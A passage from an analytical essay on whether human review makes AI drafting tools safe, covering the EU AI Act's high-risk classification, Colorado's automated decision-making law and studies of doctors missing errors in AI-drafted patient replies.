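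Her argument is weakest where an expert works closely with the software, as she acknowledges. She distinguishes a worker who watches robots build a wall from a radiologist who reviews the result of an AI diagnostic tool, and her warning is mainly about passive supervision. A doctor who rewrites a draft with the chart open resembles the radiologist, but the same doctor using the same software is closer to the worker if she approves 80 drafts in an evening and changes almost nothing.

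### Proving that review works before using the tool

Green would replace the assumption that review works with a requirement to prove it. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, a government agency would have to publish a report that answers two questions:

1. Is it appropriate to use the algorithm at all? The agency would have to show that the use doesn't violate basic rights, that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement.
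2. Can people oversee it? The agency would need experiments, usually with laypeople first and then with the officials who would use the algorithm, showing that they can do the job and that decisions improve.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already approves surveillance technology in a similar way. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use and override the algorithm. Green found that none of the policies he surveyed required testing people and algorithms together before use.

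Green's test of whether decisions improve is close to what supporters of lighter rules say they want. It is a broader version of their comparison between faulty replies with and without the tool. The two sides disagree mainly about who must produce the evidence and when. The Cures Act exclusion leaves the government to find a danger later, whereas Green would presume that review is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise.

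A hospital could run such a test fairly cheaply. It might plant 60 known errors among several hundred practice drafts and ask its doctors to review the drafts at their normal pace. If they caught 45 of the errors, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 86%. A test of this size would be enough to distinguish careful review from review in name only, but not a catch rate of 75% from one of 80%.

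The harder problem is that the test result may not apply to ordinary work. Doctors who know they are in a test will probably read more carefully, and an update to the model may change the kinds of errors it makes. A small practice might also have to rely on a vendor's test of doctors with lighter workloads.

The European Data Protection Supervisor has moved some way towards Green's position. In 2025 it called for standard measures of how well human oversight works, and suggested complementing oversight with public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also proposed that organisations should presume a system is automated where their staff rely heavily on its recommendations, though it did not offer this as an interpretation of the law.

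The same paper reports an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A recruiter may therefore be more likely to catch errors that cost her employer money than errors that deny an applicant a job. Doctors' interests are probably closer to their patients', so the result is more worrying for hiring than for clinical letters.

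The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) makes some of these ideas measurable. It lists error detection rates, limits on each reviewer's workload, and planted anomalies to test whether reviewers are paying attention. It also advises institutions to reconsider their oversight whenever they update the system, and it accepts lighter oversight for lower risks. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so no institution is required to pass it.

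The EDPS also writes that an institution should not put into production a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. That rule is sensible for a system that decides benefit claims. For drafting tools, regulators would have to count only the corrections that matter, because a doctor might edit most of her drafts for tone even if none were dangerous.

A remaining objection is that firms have no legal reason to pay for review if the law ignores it. A duty to review gives them one, but if the duty is loosely worded, a firm can meet it with a two-second glance, just as it could qualify for a loosely worded exemption. Tying lighter rules to a measured catch rate would give firms a reason to pay for careful review. A clinic whose doctors caught 90% of planted dosing errors might qualify for a shorter risk assessment. If they caught only 30%, the clinic would have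 to give them more time, get better software, or stop using the tool for messages about doses.

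## Drawing the line by how much the output shapes a decision

Measuring a catch rate takes time and money, and most clinics, courts and employers will probably never do it. The third position doesn't require that measurement because it draws the line by how much the output influences the decision. If a recruiter opens only the top ten of 500 applications that software has ranked, the software has in effect rejected the other 490, even though she signs every rejection. A second program that corrects the spelling in the rejection letters and sends them without human review is autonomous, but it has no effect on who gets the job.

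Lawyers call this test material influence. The European Commission takes its definition from a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU AI Act. A system lacks material influence under that definition if it doesn't affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, "whether human or automated". Hiring someone to approve everything the software suggests doesn't change whether it has material influence.

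A tool that strongly influences decisions isn't necessarily harmful, though. A ranking tool that made hiring fairer would change as many decisions as one that made it equally more biased. Regulators can use the test to decide which tools to scrutinize, but they still have to find out which of those tools are harmful.

### Listed purposes in the EU AI Act

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that needs a third-party assessment before sale. The second covers AI with a purpose listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

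The list is exhaustive, so a tool isn't high-risk just because people use it in a school or a police station. The list includes software that helps decide who receives a public benefit, but not software that drafts ordinary letters from doctors to patients. A tool that drafts the reply about blood-pressure tablets would therefore probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device needing third-party assessment.

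A system's classification depends on the purpose that its provider (usually the developer) intends. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, when nobody has yet reviewed its output. In paragraph 70 of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission concludes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it can't change what the system is for. It would also be odd if the human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems took them out of that category.

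Under paragraph 71, the way people work with a system can help the provider show that its task is only procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves work a person has finished. But the provider can't make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

These guidelines are late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to produce them, according to the law firm Arendt's timeline, *AI Act*. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's page still presents the text as a draft. The guidelines will not be legally binding, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

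Providers also have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The EU Council gave the amending regulation its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

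### The Article 6(3) filter

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if its intended task meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It is a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished text.
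3. It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the teacher's completed assessment without proper human review.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. Filing a visa applicant's documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label influences what the official reads. A system that improves a finished decision may make it clearer but must not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. If it proposes a substantially different decision, the second condition no longer applies.

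Human review appears only in the third condition, and only after a person has completed an assessment without the system's help. The review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer must examine both the output and the material behind the original assessment. This order makes sense because a teacher who has already graded an essay can compare her own judgment with the software's output. Green also found promising results from asking people to decide before they see an algorithm's answer.

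The fourth condition matters most for drafting tools, because people usually think of a draft as preparation, but paragraph 108 is stricter. A system that gives a benefits official general help, such as references to the relevant legal provisions, can be exempt. The Commission says that a system meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a decisive role and can't be preparatory. A system that drafts a letter refusing a benefit would therefore fail the condition, however carefully the official reads the letter.

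This is too strong as a description of how people behave, since judges often overrule risk scores. It is still practical as a rule, because a regulator can apply it by reading the product's instructions and some sample outputs, without observing how much attention officials pay.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. It would otherwise meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it profiles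 the recruiters.

This exception could apply to a lot of generated prose. A language model that lists an applicant's previous jobs may only be organising information. If it adds that she seems dependable, it has evaluated her, and the provider would have trouble arguing that the system doesn't profile people. Language models tend to add such remarks unless the tool's designers prevent it.

A provider might also try to divide a tool into parts that each look harmless. Paragraph 75 therefore treats linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, and does the same for AI agents that work together. The guidelines give the example of software for judges with many similar cases. One part extracts and groups the facts, another finds earlier decisions, and a third suggests text for the new decision. The first part could be exempt as preparation if a court used it alone,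 but not when it is used with the others.

The provider decides whether the filter applies. Before selling the system, it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Developers also make the first judgement under the American exclusion for decision-support software, but the EU's version at least leaves a public entry that a hospital or journalist could look up.

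### Four tools in a courtroom

Annex III covers AI that assists a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts. The category doesn't include tools for the parties' lawyers, because those lawyers don't act on the court's behalf. If the same model drafted the same legal argument for a lawyer and for a judge, only the judge's use would be high-risk under this heading.

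The European Commission considers many tools used in courts. Four of them, applied to a dispute over a damaged car, show how the classification changes as software performs more of the judge's analysis.

Software that transcribes a recording of a hearing, separates the speakers and corrects legal terms falls outside the listed purpose because it doesn't analyse or evaluate anything. That could change if another AI system then summarised the transcript or picked out the key arguments.

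A judge may write her decision and then use software to proofread it, improving the style without changing the content. The Commission doubts that the software assists her in applying the law at all. If it does, the second condition of the filter exempts it.

**Checking the draft for gaps.** The software compares the judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions she hasn't addressed, such as whether the car already had a dent. This also counts as improving finished work, as long as the software only lists the questions. It would lose the exemption if it assessed a witness's credibility or suggested when the dent appeared.

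The Commission classifies software as high-risk if it analyses the facts and the parties' submissions, finds the relevant law, and drafts the reasoning and the decision. It also classifies tools that draft small claims decisions or orders to pay undisputed debts as high-risk, even though the work is fairly routine, because their output is so close to the final decision.

The judge could read the whole file and sign the judgment with either the gap checker or the drafting tool, but only the gap checker contributes after she has reached a decision. A good question about the dent might still change her mind, but she has to work out the answer herself.

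The transcription example is less satisfactory. If the driver said "I did not brake" and the software drops the "not", the judge may decide the case on an error that reads naturally. The Commission accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights, but replies that the system's purpose is still only to record. It counts the influence a tool is designed to have, but not the influence of its mistakes. This is partly defensible, because human transcribers make mistakes too and the parties can go back to the recording. Still, a missing "not" could affect a decision far more than anything in a competent draft of a routine payment order.

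The Commission also places software that builds a chronology from the evidence outside the listed purpose, on the assumption that the software organises the material without evaluating it. This example is harder to defend, because the software has to select which events to include. If one witness puts the collision at nine o'clock and another at half past nine, it also has to select one time or show both. A judge who reads a timeline with only one time may not realise that the witnesses disagreed.

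### Colorado's version of the test

Colorado adopted material influence as its standard when it narrowed its AI law. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill replacing the state's broader 2024 AI act, which never took effect. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

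Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data to produce output people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a "consequential decision". Consequential decisions are mainly those about access, eligibility, selection or pay in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

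Material influence has two parts, and both must be present:

- The output is more than a de minimis (trivial) factor in the decision.
- The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. If a use meets the test, the business must tell people that it uses the technology. After a refusal or other bad outcome, the business has 30 days to explain the part the technology played. The person affected can ask it to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, so human review is mainly a remedy for that person. California's ADMT regulations take effect on the same day but apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

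The Colorado legislature also listed several everyday tools that are not ADMT, including spell-checking, calculators and firewalls. Spreadsheets are on the list only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or large language models. The legislature set no conditions for spell-checking, so a spell-checker built on a language model seems to be excluded too.

Drafting tools get a narrower exclusion. It applies only if an individual uses the tool "solely" to draft, summarise, translate, organise, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". The last phrase is awkward and, read literally, might limit the exclusion to paperwork, such as a letter asking for a missing form. If the legislature meant "or" instead of "of", the exclusion would cover any draft that a person reviews, and would be much closer to what technology companies have asked for.

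A separate exclusion covers the use of ADMT to summarise, organise or present information for human review. It applies only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The exclusion does not list drafting or translation, so a business that drafts with software has to rely on the word "solely" or show that the draft had no material influence.

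A landlord might ask a language model to summarise rental applications. If the summary gives each applicant's income, current address and preferred moving date, it probably falls outside the law. If it adds "may struggle to pay the rent", the model has made a prediction, and the exclusion doesn't apply even if the landlord reviews the summary. A tool that writes the refusal letter after the landlord has chosen a tenant is more likely to be excluded, because the legislature lists communicating decisions among the routine processes that fall outside the law as long as they don't influence the outcome.

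Colorado's law exempts most health providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from its main duties, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The patient with the blood-pressure tablets would learn from the notice that her clinic uses such software, but not whether a model drafted her reply.

### Proving that an output influenced a decision

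In most cases nobody can directly observe how much a tool's output influenced a decision. For example, a lender refuses a loan application after its software recommends refusal, and the loan officer says she would have refused it anyway. She may be right, or she may be mistaken about her own reasons.

The Colorado attorney general can write rules for settling such cases. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on what material influence should mean, and the department proposed two possible standards. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes the first as the lower threshold. Under it, a factor would be de minimis only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and not merely because other factors were more important. Both standards would presume material influence in certain circumstances and leave the business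 to rebut the presumption. In the view of Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, businesses could rebut it more easily under the second standard.

An interim draft of 6 October uses the second standard. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the draft. It presumes material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is "consistent with the outcome". A business can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, or by producing other evidence from the time of the decision.

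Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, which is correct statistically. Suppose a loan officer and a program each refuse 30% of applicants without influencing each other. Even if their choices were unrelated, both would refuse 9% of applicants and both would accept 49%, so the program's output would match the officer's decision 58% of the time. If both are good at spotting bad loans, they will agree more often. Crenshaw adds that the presumption penalises accuracy and gives firms less reason to pay for review.

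A presumption is a rule about who has to produce the evidence. The lender has the officer's notes and the software logs, while the rejected applicant has only a letter, so she would almost always lose if she first had to prove that the software influenced the decision. Putting the burden on the lender seems fair, provided that a lender whose officers decide for themselves has a workable way to show it.

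The lender could hide the software's output from its officers in a random half of cases. If officers refuse 30% of applicants when they can see the output and 26% when they can't, then, leaving chance aside, the software must have changed at least 4% of decisions. It could have changed as many as 56%, because it might have caused some refusals and prevented others, and the totals show only the net effect. For the same reason, equal refusal rates wouldn't prove that the software had no influence.

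A better method is for officers to record a provisional decision before they see the output. The lender can then count how often they change their minds, and it has a record of each case that an applicant or a regulator can check. This takes up some of the time that the software was supposed to save. A lender that can't spare that time is probably relying on the output to make its decisions, which is a fairly good reason to apply the law to the software.

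Crenshaw wants the attorney general to drop any comparison between the tool's output and the outcome. The test would instead depend on the decision-maker's authority, understanding, independent review and power to change the result. A firm can write all of these into a job description, so the change would bring back much of the exemption for reviewed tools. In October, by contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

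Even under the interim draft, Colorado has to judge the quality of human review, because a firm may rebut the presumption by showing that its staff reviewed the information independently. The EU largely avoids this by classifying a system before sale, according to its purpose. That makes the result easier for businesses to predict, but the classification may not reflect how people later use the system, for example when officials start to treat a search tool's first result as the answer. Colorado's approach can take account of such changes, but it leads to disputes about individual decisions.

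### Influence without a recommendation

Both laws seem to have been written with predictive software in mind. They refer repeatedly to scores, rankings and recommendations, which are easy to recognise. A language model can influence a decision without producing any of these. Suppose an official asks for a neutral summary of a disability claim, and the model leaves out a letter from the claimant's doctor. The summary contains no recommendation, but the official may refuse the claim because of the omission.

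The order and wording of a summary can have a similar effect. "She walks to the shop most days" and "She can reach the shop, 200 metres away, with two rests" could both accurately summarise the same statement. Colorado's phrase "other inference" might cover the choice between them, but an inference is usually a conclusion someone has drawn, so the phrase fits omissions poorly. The European Commission's draft comes closer to addressing the problem. It denies the exemption for procedural tasks to systems that hide documents or rank them by evaluating them, and it warns that selecting the key arguments from a transcript could change the transcription tool's classification. It also treats summaries of published case law as procedural, which is reasonable when a judge is searching for background but more doubtful when she relies on one summary to decide a case.

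A strict rule would treat every summary of an individual's file as materially influential. That would be accurate, since people ask for summaries to rely on them. But it would also put a tool that condenses 300 pages for a benefits official under the same duties as one that tells the official which applicants to refuse. A narrower rule could cover summaries only when the official decides without opening the file, though a regulator would then need to know whether officials open the files.

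Draft judgments are also harder to test than credit scores. A bank can compare credit scores with who repaid, and calculate whether the errors fall more heavily on women or on men. A draft judgment has no similar check, because two good judges might reason differently and both be right. Testers can count false citations and misreported facts, but they would find it much harder to say whether the draft gave too little weight to one side's best argument.

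General-purpose chatbots are another difficulty because their developers rarely intend them for any listed purpose. If a judge pastes a case file into one and asks for a reasoned decision, the developer can say that it never meant the product for courts. Article 25 of the EU Act can transfer the provider's duties to someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose, which here might be the court. In Colorado, chatbots that answer consumers' questions are not ADMT if their terms of use forbid consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions. A landlord who uses one to choose a tenant presumably intends it for such a decision, whatever the terms say, but the attorney general would have to learn of that use.

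Finally, much professional writing, such as a police report, doesn't make or recommend a decision about anyone. Annex III doesn't list report writing among its law-enforcement purposes, and criminal charges are not among Colorado's consequential decisions. Yet a prosecutor may rely on the report when deciding whether to bring a charge, or a judge when setting bail, without knowing that a model wrote the first draft. If the model writes that the suspect reached for a pocket when he was raising his hands, the main safeguard is the officer who reads the draft before signing it.

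## Do reviewers catch errors in well-written AI drafts?

An officer who signs a draft report, or a doctor who approves a draft reply, protects other people only from the mistakes she notices. The experiment closest to this situation used messages to patients. Biro and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. They asked the doctors to review, edit and "send" 18 AI-generated replies to fictitious patients. Four of the replies contained a significant error:

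- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error in four faulty AI drafts. The average doctor missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

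Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Yet in a survey afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

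Biro and colleagues had no control group of doctors answering the same messages unaided, so nobody knows how many of them would also have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The simulation could also have distorted the catch rate in either direction. Doctors may read less carefully when no real patient can come to harm, but more than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, which should have made an alert reader suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that the catch rate can be low, but 20 doctors and four errors are too few to establish a typical rate.

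### Why reviewers read past mistakes

A doctor who reads fifty good drafts in a row learns that checking rarely finds anything. Biro and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their experiment, because most of the drafts were sound. In a study described in the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up the same kind of trust. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of the fall they caused, but it does show that expertise gives only partial protection.

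A draft also lets a doctor ask only whether a reply seems reasonable, instead of working out what might be wrong with the patient. Psychologists call the influence of a first answer anchoring. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a July 2026 statement about a study of patient messages, gives an example. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, and the AI suggested telling her that the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who had started by improving the dietary advice might never have thought to ask that.

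A 2024 study fits this account but doesn't prove it. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested replies drafted by GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. The replies that doctors had edited resembled the drafts, which could mean that the drafts anchored the doctors' judgment or just that the doctors found most of the content useful.

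Omissions should be especially hard to catch. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, observes that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in a draft brief points to an important case it leaves out. To find that case, she has to repeat the research the tool was supposed to do. AI reviewers have the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI judges could usually tell a clinical note with an added or altered fact from a clean one, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing.

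Human reviewers may be different. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors in Biro's experiment caught a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of objective errors. That comparison rests on very few errors, but it doesn't support the idea that omissions are uniquely hard for human readers to catch. Williams goes too far in concluding that review can't catch omissions "even in principle", because a doctor who has treated the patient on blood-pressure tablets for years may notice at once that the draft doesn't ask about falls.

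She will need to notice such things fairly often, because some models rarely ask questions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%. For three small language models without special adaptation, the figures were 2% and 5%. The same models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for the clinicians.

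Errors can also be hard to spot when the wording gives no sign of them. Fox and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. To catch this, the reader has to remember that the consultation took place by phone, since the wording looks like that of any other examination. However, nobody seems to have tested directly whether fluent prose makes reviewers more deferential. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that isolated the effect. Most of the doctors in Biro's study also missed the typo in the name of a medicine, so even a visible flaw may not make a reader stop.

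*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A doctor can confirm a dose by opening the chart, but she has to think through the case to confirm that halving it is safe.

### Editing a draft is not the same as checking it

Hospitals can easily count how much doctors change in AI drafts, but Seegmiller and colleagues, who did the study behind the Dartmouth statement, give a reason not to use that count to measure how carefully doctors review. They drew on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. Their method compares a model's draft with the reply a clinician wrote to the same message, and estimates how many sentences the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

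Drafts from the best models reduced the expected editing by only 25% to 26%, about the same as the 24% saved by using another clinician's reply as the draft. A colleague's reply is presumably competent, so most of the expected edits must come from differences in judgement and style. A doctor might therefore rewrite half of a draft to suit her own style without noticing that it gives the wrong dose.

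According to the Dartmouth statement, physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. This may be true of long drafts, but the researchers haven't yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when doctors edit less than 30% of the content. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message, which reviewing may cancel out. The 75 health professionals in the underlying study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), used only 19.4% of the drafts.

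Newer drafts seem to need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point quality scale, drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95, while drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the second group much less. If doctors find errors partly by accident while rewriting, they have fewer chances to find them in a draft that needs no rewriting. The study did not establish whether the better-rated drafts were safer.

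### Trials with deliberately faulty advice

Randomised trials can isolate the effect of bad advice, although most test diagnosis rather than drafting. In Pakistan, researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20).

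The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was good and in 76.1% when half of it was faulty. The drop in accuracy on the faulty cases alone was probably about twice as large, because the other half had good advice in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three unaltered cases, the second group got about 62% of the altered ones right. The doctors therefore resisted bad advice more often than not, and did considerably better than Biro's doctors. One likely reason is that they had to produce a diagnosis themselves, whereas Biro's doctors only had to let a message through.

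The trial compared faulty advice with perfect advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. Other experiments suggest that they might have, at least when the advice was faulty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations also made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

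### When a better model is safer

If *e* is the share of drafts that are faulty and *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch, the share of replies that reach patients with an error is *e* × (1 − *c*). Combining the 7% of GPT-4 drafts that were unsafe with the one-third catch rate in Biro's experiment gives about 47 unsafe replies per 1,000. This estimate is very rough because the two studies used different errors and different doctors.

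A better model lowers *e*. If reviewers then relax, *c* falls too. Replacing a model and its reviewers (*e*₁, *c*₁) with a better model and less attentive reviewers (*e*₂, *c*₂) makes patients safer only if

(1 − *c*₂) / (1 − *c*₁) < *e*₁ / *e*₂.

In words, the share of errors that reviewers miss must grow by a smaller factor than the one by which the model's errors shrink. Suppose an older model makes an error in 5% of drafts and a newer one in 1% (both figures are invented):

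| Model and review | Error rate | Catch rate | Faulty replies sent per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful review | 5% | 90% | 5 |
| Newer model, equally careful review | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| Newer model, relaxed review | 1% | 40% | 6 |
| Older model, review as in Biro's experiment | 5% | 33% | 33 |
| Newer model, review as in Biro's experiment | 1% | 33% | 7 |
| Newer model, no review | 1% | 0% | 10 |

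Less careful review is most likely to cancel the newer model's benefit when reviewers were careful to begin with. Because the newer model makes a fifth as many errors, reviewers who used to miss 10% of errors can miss up to 50% without leaving patients worse off. Reviewers who used to miss two thirds can't get five times worse, so the newer model is safer for their patients even if they stop reading the drafts altogether. A hospital that doesn't know what share of errors its doctors catch can't tell which of these situations it is in.

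Whether the tool reduces errors depends on how often doctors make mistakes in replies they write themselves. If 2% of those replies contain mistakes, patients receive 20 faulty replies per 1,000 without the tool, and only the older model with poor review leads to more. If 0.4% do, patients receive four per 1,000, and only the newer model with careful review leads to fewer.

Reviewers may have good reason to check less carefully when drafts improve. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is equally likely to reveal an error that is still there. Each minute is worth less than the last, because any error is more likely to have been found already. The worker knows how often drafts are wrong and stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work on average. If an error takes five minutes on average to find and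 ten to repair, but takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later if it gets through, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that threshold, errors get through at the same rate of 0.85%, whether the model is wrong in 10% of drafts or in 1%. The worker checks for about 12 minutes in the first case and less than one in the second, so the catch rate drops from 92% to 15% even though the worker is unbiased.

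Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and few doctors have 12 minutes for a message, but the model is useful for thinking about who bears the consequences of a missed error. If only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the doctor and the rest on the patient or the hospital, her threshold rises to 10%, and she would have no selfish reason to check drafts that are wrong one time in ten.

Reviewers miss more errors when they trust the drafter too much. Lijo tested this by having AI reviewers check figures in AI-written business briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter made errors ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but it separates the effect of a false belief from the effects of fatigue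 and time pressure.

An organisation must check many drafts before it can decide that they no longer need checking. Lijo calculates that, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it must audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), the audit of the three AI scribes, used AI models to verify suspected mistakes in 565 notes. Changing only the models' instructions moved the share of suspected mistakes they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Two hospitals could therefore publish very different error rates for the same software.

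### When a person and a model do better together

The formula omits one thing that a reviewer can do, which is to spoil a correct draft. If *s* is the share of correct outputs that still lead to a wrong result, the total share of wrong results is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

In an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After giving their own answer, the doctors saw a model's answer with links to its sources and could then change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with the model than without it.

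Based on the study's counts, the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those 92 (34%), but they reached the wrong answer in 67 decisions where the model was right. The 61 uncaught model errors and these 67 decisions make up the 17.4% of final decisions that were wrong.

In 44 of the 61 uncaught errors, the doctor had already chosen a wrong answer before seeing the model's. In the other 17, the doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one. So automation bias explains less than a third of the missed errors here, and lack of knowledge explains most of the rest. Telling these doctors to be more sceptical would have done little good unless they also looked up the answer. More scepticism might also have added to the 67 decisions in which they failed to benefit when the model was correct.

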